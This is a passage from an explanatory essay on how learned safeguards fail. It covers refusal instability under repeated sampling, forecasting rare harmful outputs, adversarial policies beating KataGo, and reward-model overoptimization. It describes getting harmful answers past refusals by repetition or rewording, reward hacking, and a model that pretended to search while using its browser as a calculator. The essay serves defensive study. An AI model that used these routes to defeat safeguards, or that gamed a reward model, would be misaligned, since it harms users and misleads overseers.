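Alternatively, the original photograph may have shown an 80 sign that someone mislabeled as 30. The classifier would then have learned the mistake, and the alteration disturbed it enough to produce the right answer. The tool reports a failure even though the classifier is correct. The remedy is to fix the label, because retraining on the altered image with the label 30 would reinforce the mistake.

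The saved file and the two labels are the same in all three cases, so somebody has to look at the image. Comparing the network with another helps only if the other did not learn from the same mistake. Pei and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the 9s in a digit dataset as 1s and trained a network on the altered data. By searching for images on which it disagreed with a network trained on clean data, they traced 95.6% of the mislabelled samples. Someone who doubts their only dataset can't make this comparison because they have no clean network.

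### A bug has a location, an error rate has a distribution

The numerical error that TensorFuzz found was an ordinary bug. It came from an unsafe formula, and rewriting that formula removes every failure it causes. The disagreements between the classifier and its compressed copy don't come from a faulty line of code that a programmer could rewrite.

For such errors, a tester can state a rate over some distribution of inputs. If *f*(*x*) is the network's answer and *y*(*x*) the right one, the error rate is the probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*) when *x* is drawn from a distribution *D*. The rate means little unless *D* is specified. The compressed classifier disagreed with the original on none of 10,000 ordinary test images, which suggests a rate below about 0.03% on images of that kind. Yet the fuzzer found a disagreement close to most of the images it tried. These findings are consistent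 because ordinary images seldom fall on those nearby points, while the fuzzer searches for them.

Repair also changes the rate, often modestly. Pei and colleagues added 100 error-causing images to the 60,000 they had used to train their digit classifiers, then trained for five more rounds. Average accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial images. This gain is useful, but it does not show that retraining fixed any particular failure or introduced no new ones.

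### Why silence hurts the defender more than the tester

A deliberate tester can work around the missing crash by choosing inputs with known labels, making only small changes to them, and running as many comparison networks as the budget allows. False alarms hardly matter to someone who needs only one real failure. In Terragni's sample, 62% of reports were real. At that rate, the chance that five independent reports include at least one real failure is 1 − 0.38⁵, or about 99%. A tester who wants a complete list has a much harder job, because somebody must check every report and comparing the networks can't reveal errors they all share.

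The defender of a deployed system has no labels for the inputs that arrive. Suppose a classifier handles 100,000 requests and gets 100 of them wrong. A second network disagrees with it on half of those errors and on 1% of the requests it handled correctly. If each disagreement raises an alert, the defender receives about 1,050 alerts, of which 50 are real, and gets no alert for the other 50 errors. These numbers are invented, but when errors are rare, even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms.

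Developers in OSS-Fuzz usually fixed a bug within days of receiving a file that crashed their program. A flaw in a learned safeguard causes no crash, so developers may never start to fix it, and it is more likely to last. Yet a search finds such flaws at least as easily as it finds bugs in ordinary code. Training can also find them without a crash, because it follows the reward.

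## Language model refusals that fail only some of the time

A chatbot, unlike an image classifier, may refuse the same request a thousand times and then comply. Its language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible token and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws a token other than the most likely one, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely.

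Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Another language model judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or complied. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got more than one verdict, with an average of 25%, or 11% if partial answers count as refusals. The instability was concentrated in certain topics. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same verdict for 89% of the requests about copyrighted text, but for none of those about self-harm.

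Sampling 20 answers to a request usually misses failures that occur much less often than once in 20 answers. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues therefore sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once at temperature 0, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

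A trained judge also labelled these answers, and one false alarm per 10,000 answers would be enough to mark 63% of the requests as failures. The same judge marked 17.9% of the requests as failures for Olmo, so its false alarm rate on Olmo's answers was at most about 1 in 50,000. Unless the judge is much less accurate on Llama's answers, most of Llama's increase is real.

### Answers vary even at temperature 0

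In Larsen's tests, the verdict changed for 5 to 12% of the requests even at temperature 0, which should make a model deterministic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Repeating the calculation with the same batch would give the same result, but users can't control who else is sending requests.

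*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the effect negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) found no overall effect of batching on refusals, in a test that could detect a change as small as 4.7 percentage points. The rare changes were more often towards unsafe answers. Some of the changes Larsen found also came from the judge. Of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5 seemed inconsistent at temperature 0, at least 9 had received five identical answers that the judge labelled differently.

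Engineers can remove the rounding differences by always adding the numbers in the same order, though this usually makes the model slower. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's forum, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different completions before this change and one after it. A deterministic model's failures are reproducible, and reproducible bugs were much easier to fix in OSS-Fuzz. But a query that gets past the model's refusals will then do so every time, for anyone who finds it.

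### Two safeguards with the same average failure rate

Suppose two safeguards both fail one time in a million on average. The first is uniform, so it has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time someone sends any query. The second is concentrated, so it always fails on one query in a million and never fails on the others.

| Chance of at least one failure | Uniform safeguard | Concentrated safeguard |
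|---|---|---|
| One random query, sent once | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| One random query, sent a million times | 63% | 1 in a million |
| A million random queries, sent once each | 63% | 63% |
| A query that has already failed, sent again | 1 in a million | 100% |

The 63% comes from 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, the same formula that gives a fuzzer's chance of triggering a bug. A test that sends each query once can't distinguish the two safeguards, however many queries it includes.

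A uniform safeguard, which is equally likely to fail on any query, and a concentrated one, which always fails on a few queries and never on the rest, call for different attacks and repairs. An attacker can get any query past the uniform safeguard by repeating it enough times. Repeating a refused query doesn't work against the concentrated safeguard, so the attacker has to find one that gets through, but can then reuse it indefinitely. The defender can reproduce that failure and fix it. Blocking a query that once got past the uniform safeguard achieves almost nothing, because that query was no more likely to get through than any other.

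Real models fall between these extremes. If *p* is the chance that a model fails to refuse a given query on one attempt, the chance that it fails at least once in *k* attempts at a randomly chosen query is 1 − E[(1 − *p*)ᵏ], where E is the average over queries. For a given average *p*, repetition helps an attacker most when all queries have the same *p*. Suppose the average is 0.5. If every query has that *p*, only 0.2% of queries are still refused every time after nine attempts. If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the figure is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99.

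Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For each query, the chance that the refusal has never failed in *k* attempts shrinks exponentially with *k*. But the average of this chance over queries shrinks only as *k*⁻ᵇ if the density of queries near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹. The even spread is the case *b* = 1. The queries whose refusals almost never fail therefore determine how much an attacker gains from further repetition.

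The spread can also reverse a comparison between models. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more requests when they sampled 1,000 answers for each. They also had another model reword the requests in 25 ordinary ways. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A rate measured on one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the request in general.

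### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

The expected number of failures is the number of queries multiplied by the average failure rate. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million rate means about a thousand failures a day, but a test of a few thousand queries will probably show none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict such failures.

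Jones and colleagues estimate each test query's failure probability, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer. The second method takes much less computation, but it misses harmful answers that use other words. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough value for *Q*(1,000), but *Q*(100,000) requires extrapolation. To extrapolate, they convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of *n*.

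The straight line means that each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻¹⁰, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁸. The exponent has shrunk by a fifth. The line then predicts 10⁻⁶·⁴ for one query in 10,000 and about 10⁻⁵·¹ for one in 100,000. To find the chance of at least one failure among *n* queries that each receive one answer, Jones and colleagues draw probabilities from the test results and the extrapolated tail, then calculate

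1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

This can be high even if no single query is likely to fail.

Their main experiments used Claude models and automatically written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries. For the average error to be that large, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually informative but occasionally very wrong. Its forecasts were too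 low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method.

The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment that came closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts' average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the test would remain the highest gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of 3.

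The method relies on the test containing early signs of later failures. It would work on the uniform safeguard, whose probabilities are all the same, but on the concentrated safeguard a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly give 1,000 zeros, leaving nothing to extrapolate from. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that users don't adapt their queries to the model's answers. They checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, whereas forecasting from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating across six.

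### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by plain repetition takes tens of thousands of answers per query. Angell and colleagues reduced this with importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. They sample answers from a modified copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the modification:

estimate = (1/*k*) Σᵢ [*p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)] *h*(*x*ᵢ)

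Here *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the original model's probability of producing answer *x*ᵢ, *q*(*x*ᵢ) is the copy's, and *h*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. If the copy gives a particular harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 100,000, each occurrence in the copy's samples counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from plain repetition but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, used a less safety-trained variant of Qwen 3 4B in a similar way and report a thirtyfold reduction in samples.

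The correction can fail if the copy misbehaves in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that when the copy rarely produces a kind of failure that the original is prone to, a few samples receive enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model. Their method repeatedly shifts effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure, much as a fuzzer keeps inputs that have reached new code.

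These techniques favour the defender because they need access to the model's internal calculations or output probabilities. A developer has this access, but someone using a chatbot normally sees only the answers.

### What a test without failures proves

If a safeguard's answers vary randomly, defenders can also repeat a query and detect a failure rate of 1% or 0.1% before anyone has exploited it. When a deterministic safeguard blocks a query, the result doesn't show how close it came to failing.

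Even a test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 trials the limit is 0.1%, and a limit of one in a million takes three million trials. If the judge notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles.

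The limit applies to only one query's failure rate if all three thousand answers were to that query. If the trials instead used three thousand random queries with one answer each, the limit applies to the average failure rate across queries of that kind, and individual queries may still fail every time.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to make test queries match real ones as closely as possible by taking the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations and having a new OpenAI model write the next answer. For GPT-5.4, they also set a threshold of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000, above which they expected to detect any new type of misbehaviour in a sample of some 700,000 real answers. This threshold is almost seven times the 3/*n* limit because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared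 at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. The audit found no new types. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in such a sample.

The forecasts for known types of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in real use. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, for cases where the model used the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. But usage does change as people find new applications and connect new tools, and the estimates hold only for the kinds of conversations in the sample.

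As with the compressed digit classifier, the limit doesn't apply to queries found by searching for failures. The concentrated safeguard would almost certainly pass a test of 3,000 random queries, but an attacker who knows the one query it fails on succeeds every time. Training goes further than such a search because it can make a rare success frequent. When it does, a failure rate measured before training no longer applies to the trained model.

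## Go programs retrained after losing to adversaries

It is hard to measure on chatbots whether retraining a learned safeguard can keep up with a persistent search for ways around it, because people disagree about which answers are failures. This is easier to measure in the board game Go, where every finished game has a winner. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and the game ends when both players pass.

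### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

KataGo is an open-source Go program that combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these numbers to explore continuations. Its size is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with as few as 64 visits. It learned by playing against itself (self-play) and adjusting its network to predict the eventual winner and the moves its search ranked highest.

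Self-play should remove easy exploits, because each copy of the program is rewarded for beating the other. To look for exploits that self-play had missed, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a separate adversary network against a frozen copy of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They used KataGo's own training method with two main changes. The adversary trained only on its own moves, so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo, and its search queried the frozen network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary had no access to KataGo's parameters. A randomly initialized network would lose every game against a strong opponent, so the adversary first played early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

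The first adversary trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing while behind on points, then passed too, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it still has legal moves outside its own secure territory. With that rule in place, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

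Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a search that takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

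Yet the adversary plays ordinary Go badly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage over humans. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, but he started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

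### Three defences and the attacks that followed

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

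In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. The table gives their results alongside the earlier ones. Each compute share includes the compute used for any earlier adversary from which the attacker was developed. The undefended version's share is 10% here, not 14%, because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's own training compute.

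| Program attacked | Attack | Attacker's win rate (program's visits per move) | Attacker's compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Cyclic | 97% (4,096) | 10% |
| KataGo May 2023, retrained | Cyclic | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| KataGo December 2023, retrained | Cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo December 2023, retrained | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
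| KataGo May 2024, retrained | Cyclic | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and retraining | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and retraining | Cyclic, fresh adversary | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Transformer program | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The official defence was to train KataGo on known losing positions, and it worked against each attack the developers knew about. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents it from recapturing. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from the newest cyclic one to the training games. By May the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then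 trained an older cyclic adversary against the May network. It learned to form a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games.

Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo, searching with 256 visits, soon won over 95% of games against the adversary it had just trained on, and it could usually beat the earlier adversaries too. But the ninth adversary, which KataGo had not trained on, beat the final version in most games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits. A new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions also won most games against the final version, but only when KataGo searched less.

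*A different architecture.* KataGo's network was convolutional, so it built up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that such a network had learned a simple method of passing information about empty neighbouring points from stone to stone. This method works in more than 99.9% of cases, and self-play produced too few rings of stones for the network to learn a better one. Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by training a Go program that used a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which can relate distant points directly. The original adversary had not been trained against this program but still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. With further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Its compute share of 467% is high mainly because the transformer had received so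 little training itself. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause, and the shortage of examples in self-play is a likely one.

All of these networks date from 2024 or earlier. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reported that a mixture of convolutional and transformer layers judged cyclic positions more accurately, but it tested the network on positions from Wang and colleagues' existing games rather than against a newly trained attacker. In summer 2026, KataGo released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is evidence about ordinary play, at which the 2022 network was already superhuman when the cyclic attack beat it.

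### A patch and a retraining compared

The same program received a software patch for the pass attack and retraining for the cyclic attack, which allows a direct comparison. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers could patch the pass attack by hand, but the cyclic attack is hard to defend against.

The patch was local because passing is a single kind of move. A rule can forbid it in defined circumstances, and anyone can read the rule and see that the trick no longer works. The patched program won about 46% of its games against the unpatched one, so the rule weakened it only slightly. The cyclic attack has no single move to forbid, because it exploits a mistake in how the network evaluates a whole group of stones, and that evaluation depends on millions of parameters.

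Retraining changes those parameters everywhere at once, which could have helped the defender, but KataGo's repairs carried over from one ring to another much less than a human's would. They covered the rings in its training games but not rings with a different size or a different group inside. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who knows how to beat one of these attacks almost certainly knows how to beat them all, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

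Broad changes also have side effects. After nine rounds of retraining, KataGo lost 66% of ordinary games to the 2022 version it descended from. The official training run protected KataGo's ordinary strength by devoting far fewer games to cyclic positions, which may have left it with a weaker defence.

It is harder to tell whether retraining creates new flaws or just leads attackers to old ones. The gift attack worked much better against the December 2023 network than against older ones, but KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudged the same positions. The difference probably arose because the attacker had specialised in the version it trained against, not because a year of retraining had created the flaw.

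*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern in a network that identifies errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% but lowered ordinary accuracy from about 96% to 94.5%. Successful attacks on the original weak spot fell by 96%. A newly trained attacker then found a weak spot that the first one had not used.

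Patching has the same limitation, since the rule against passing did nothing about rings. The rule even helped the attackers, who had added it partly to keep their adversaries from getting stuck on the pass trick, which fails once KataGo searches even a little. With the rule in place, they found an attack that still works when KataGo searches with millions of visits. But a patch lets developers be sure the old flaw is gone. Retraining gives them only a win rate, which in the nine-round experiment rarely reached 100% even against the adversary that KataGo had just trained on.

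Whether the repair step failed in Go therefore depends on what counts as one flaw. Retraining fixed most of the flaws within months if each variety of ring counts as a separate one, but if the flaw is that KataGo misjudges rings in general, it remained in May 2024, after 17 months of retraining.

### Whether retraining makes attacks expensive

FAR.AI, which employed several of the researchers, compared the security of machine learning unfavourably with that of traditional software in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. It argued that software security has notably improved over time. Major operating systems almost certainly still contain flaws that would let a remote attacker take full control, but most attackers can't find one, whereas learned systems are often alarmingly easy to exploit. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences for machine learning, describes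 a cycle in which researchers build a defence against a particular attack and a different attack then breaks it.

The Go experiments partly contradict this. After 1,401 GPU-days of training (one GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 processor running for a day), the fresh adversary won only 4% of games against the nine-times-retrained KataGo at 4,096 visits. The original adversary, trained for 2,223 GPU-days, had won 97% against the undefended version at the same number of visits. Another new adversary, developed from the original, also stalled, at 5%. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that with much more retraining, exploiting KataGo could take too much computation to be practical.

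Repairs also take little compute once somebody has the attack. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and retraining KataGo took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. But a defender who wants to repair a flaw before anyone uses it must also spend the compute to find it.

The official KataGo networks give less reason for optimism. Starting from an existing cyclic adversary, Tseng and colleagues needed a further 1,155 GPU-days to reach a 47% win rate against the May 2023 network, 1,098 to reach 65% against the December 2023 network and 293 to reach 75% against the May 2024 network. They attribute the last drop to a faster training schedule and luck rather than a weaker KataGo, and three attacks are too few to establish a trend. Still, the computing power needed did not rise with each new attack, whereas in Böhme and Falk's result for fuzzing, each further bug multiplies it. One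 difference is that an attacker who can reuse the previous attack doesn't have to start the search again.

These amounts of compute are also upper limits, since someone might find an attack that needs less. A stalled attack doesn't prove that a program is secure either. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly learned a strategy that worked against strong search. On this evidence, FAR.AI's contrast still held for the networks of 2024. Retraining made some attacks several times harder, but a research group could still carry out the ones that remained.

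### How far Go resembles a safeguard under training

Go should favour the defender, because KataGo is trained solely to resist an opponent, while most AI systems are trained for other aims too. The attacker in Go is also limited to legal moves, whereas a policy trained against a grader can output any text. If retraining struggles to fix a known class of flaws even in Go, it will probably struggle with graders and filters too.

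Go also has an unusually good test oracle, but Tseng and colleagues still had to correct it. While training the gift attacker, they noticed that it was dragging games out to the 900-move limit, where the training program scored the unfinished board. They worried that the attacker could win from positions it would have lost if play had continued. Counting these games as losses cut the share that reached the limit from 59% to 22%. They then made the penalty worse than any ordinary defeat, which ended the stalling.

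The attackers had advantages that a policy in ordinary training may lack. They could query a frozen opponent as often as they liked, and they were rewarded only for beating it. In ordinary training, developers can update a reward model while a policy trains against it, and FAR.AI expects less exploitation of a safeguard that does not supply the training signal. An attacker that started from random play and had a tenth of KataGo's compute was also unlikely to win through stronger overall play, so the easiest way to win was to get KataGo to blunder.

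Tseng and colleagues started one attacker from KataGo's own network, which plays Go very well, and trained it against a frozen copy of that network. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other attackers had clearly progressed. It might have improved eventually, but in that time it did not find the flaw that attackers starting from bad play had found.

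## Learned reward models under training pressure

Researchers rewarded the attackers in Go only for beating KataGo, but developers train chatbots to get high scores, often from a reward model. Reward models differ from the programs in OSS-Fuzz in every respect considered so far. Their errors are statistical, developers can retrain them, and their wrong scores are not visibly different from correct ones.

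To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The model gives the answers scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, and training adjusts it until its scores fit the recorded choices under this formula:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point lead to an 88% chance. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

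### A large model in place of the human

Measuring how badly optimization against a learned reward model can go wrong would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to measure how the true score changed.

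They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model stays as it is but writes *n* answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which indicates how far the optimized policy π has moved from the original policy π₀:

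KL = average of log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] over answers *y* drawn from π

This is zero if nothing has changed, and for best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* = √KL, the gain in true score closely followed these curves:

Best-of-*n*: R = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

Reinforcement learning: R = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, *a* reflects how fast the true score rises at first, and *b* how strongly further optimization pulls it down. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and returns to zero at twice that distance. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, it gives these values:

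| Answers per prompt (*n*) | KL | *d* | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The last row extrapolates well beyond 60,000.

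The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL than best-of-*n* before the true score peaked, because each training step starts from the policy that the last step produced, while best-of-*n* searches close to the original policy. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare methods.

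With both methods, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Without a gold model, a developer would have seen only improvement. Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to the original, but in this experiment the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at any given KL, so a developer would still have to know where the gold score peaked.

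Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so they withstood more optimization. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference. The true score peaked at almost the same KL for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was nearly the same for both. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they caution that neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. A policy that could do so might not follow these curves.

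### Why the true score falls

Random errors alone would shrink the gains from optimization, but more optimization would still not lower the true score. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing the highest-scoring answer then partly selects for noise that raises the score. If the noise varies as much as the true score, only half of any rise in the measured score is real, on average.

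Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding longer answers after the extra length stops helping. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same problem.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, built an example with 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the reward model's score equal to the true score except among its highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. If the faulty region is the top 5%, an audit of random answers will find the scores correct 95% of the time. But the highest-scoring of 50 random answers will come from the faulty region with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. As the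 number of answers sampled increased, the true score of the selected answer first rose and then collapsed.

### How much optimization the data can support

Khalaf and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with small open models. They trained reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement among people. The rise and fall appeared again, though not in every run. They also prove that under certain conditions the true score has at most one peak or trough.

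Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for one using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons *M* from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true score that best-of-*n* reached with each reward model. This peak grew roughly as √(log *M*).

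They also derived an upper limit on the gain in a simplified setting where the true scores of different answers are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the KL the developer allows, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller term in the braces sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise the limit, and only more comparisons can.

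Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted KL should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under this rule, each additional unit of KL requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. In Böhme and Falk's law for fuzzing, each additional bug multiplies the searcher's work, but with a learned reward model the defender's work multiplies too. For best-of-*n*, where KL is close to log *n* − 1, sampling ten times as many answers requires about ten times as many human judgements.

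The measurements clearly rule out faster growth. For the smallest reward model, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. But log *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain. The theory also predicts that the true score levels off rather than falls, because it assumes the reward model makes the best possible use of its data.

A KL limit that is safe in one training run may be unsafe in another, even with the same method. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examined a form of reinforcement learning that encourages varied answers instead of penalizing distance from the original model. At similar KL, a model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely over-optimized, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse.

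### How a reward for nerdiness produced goblins

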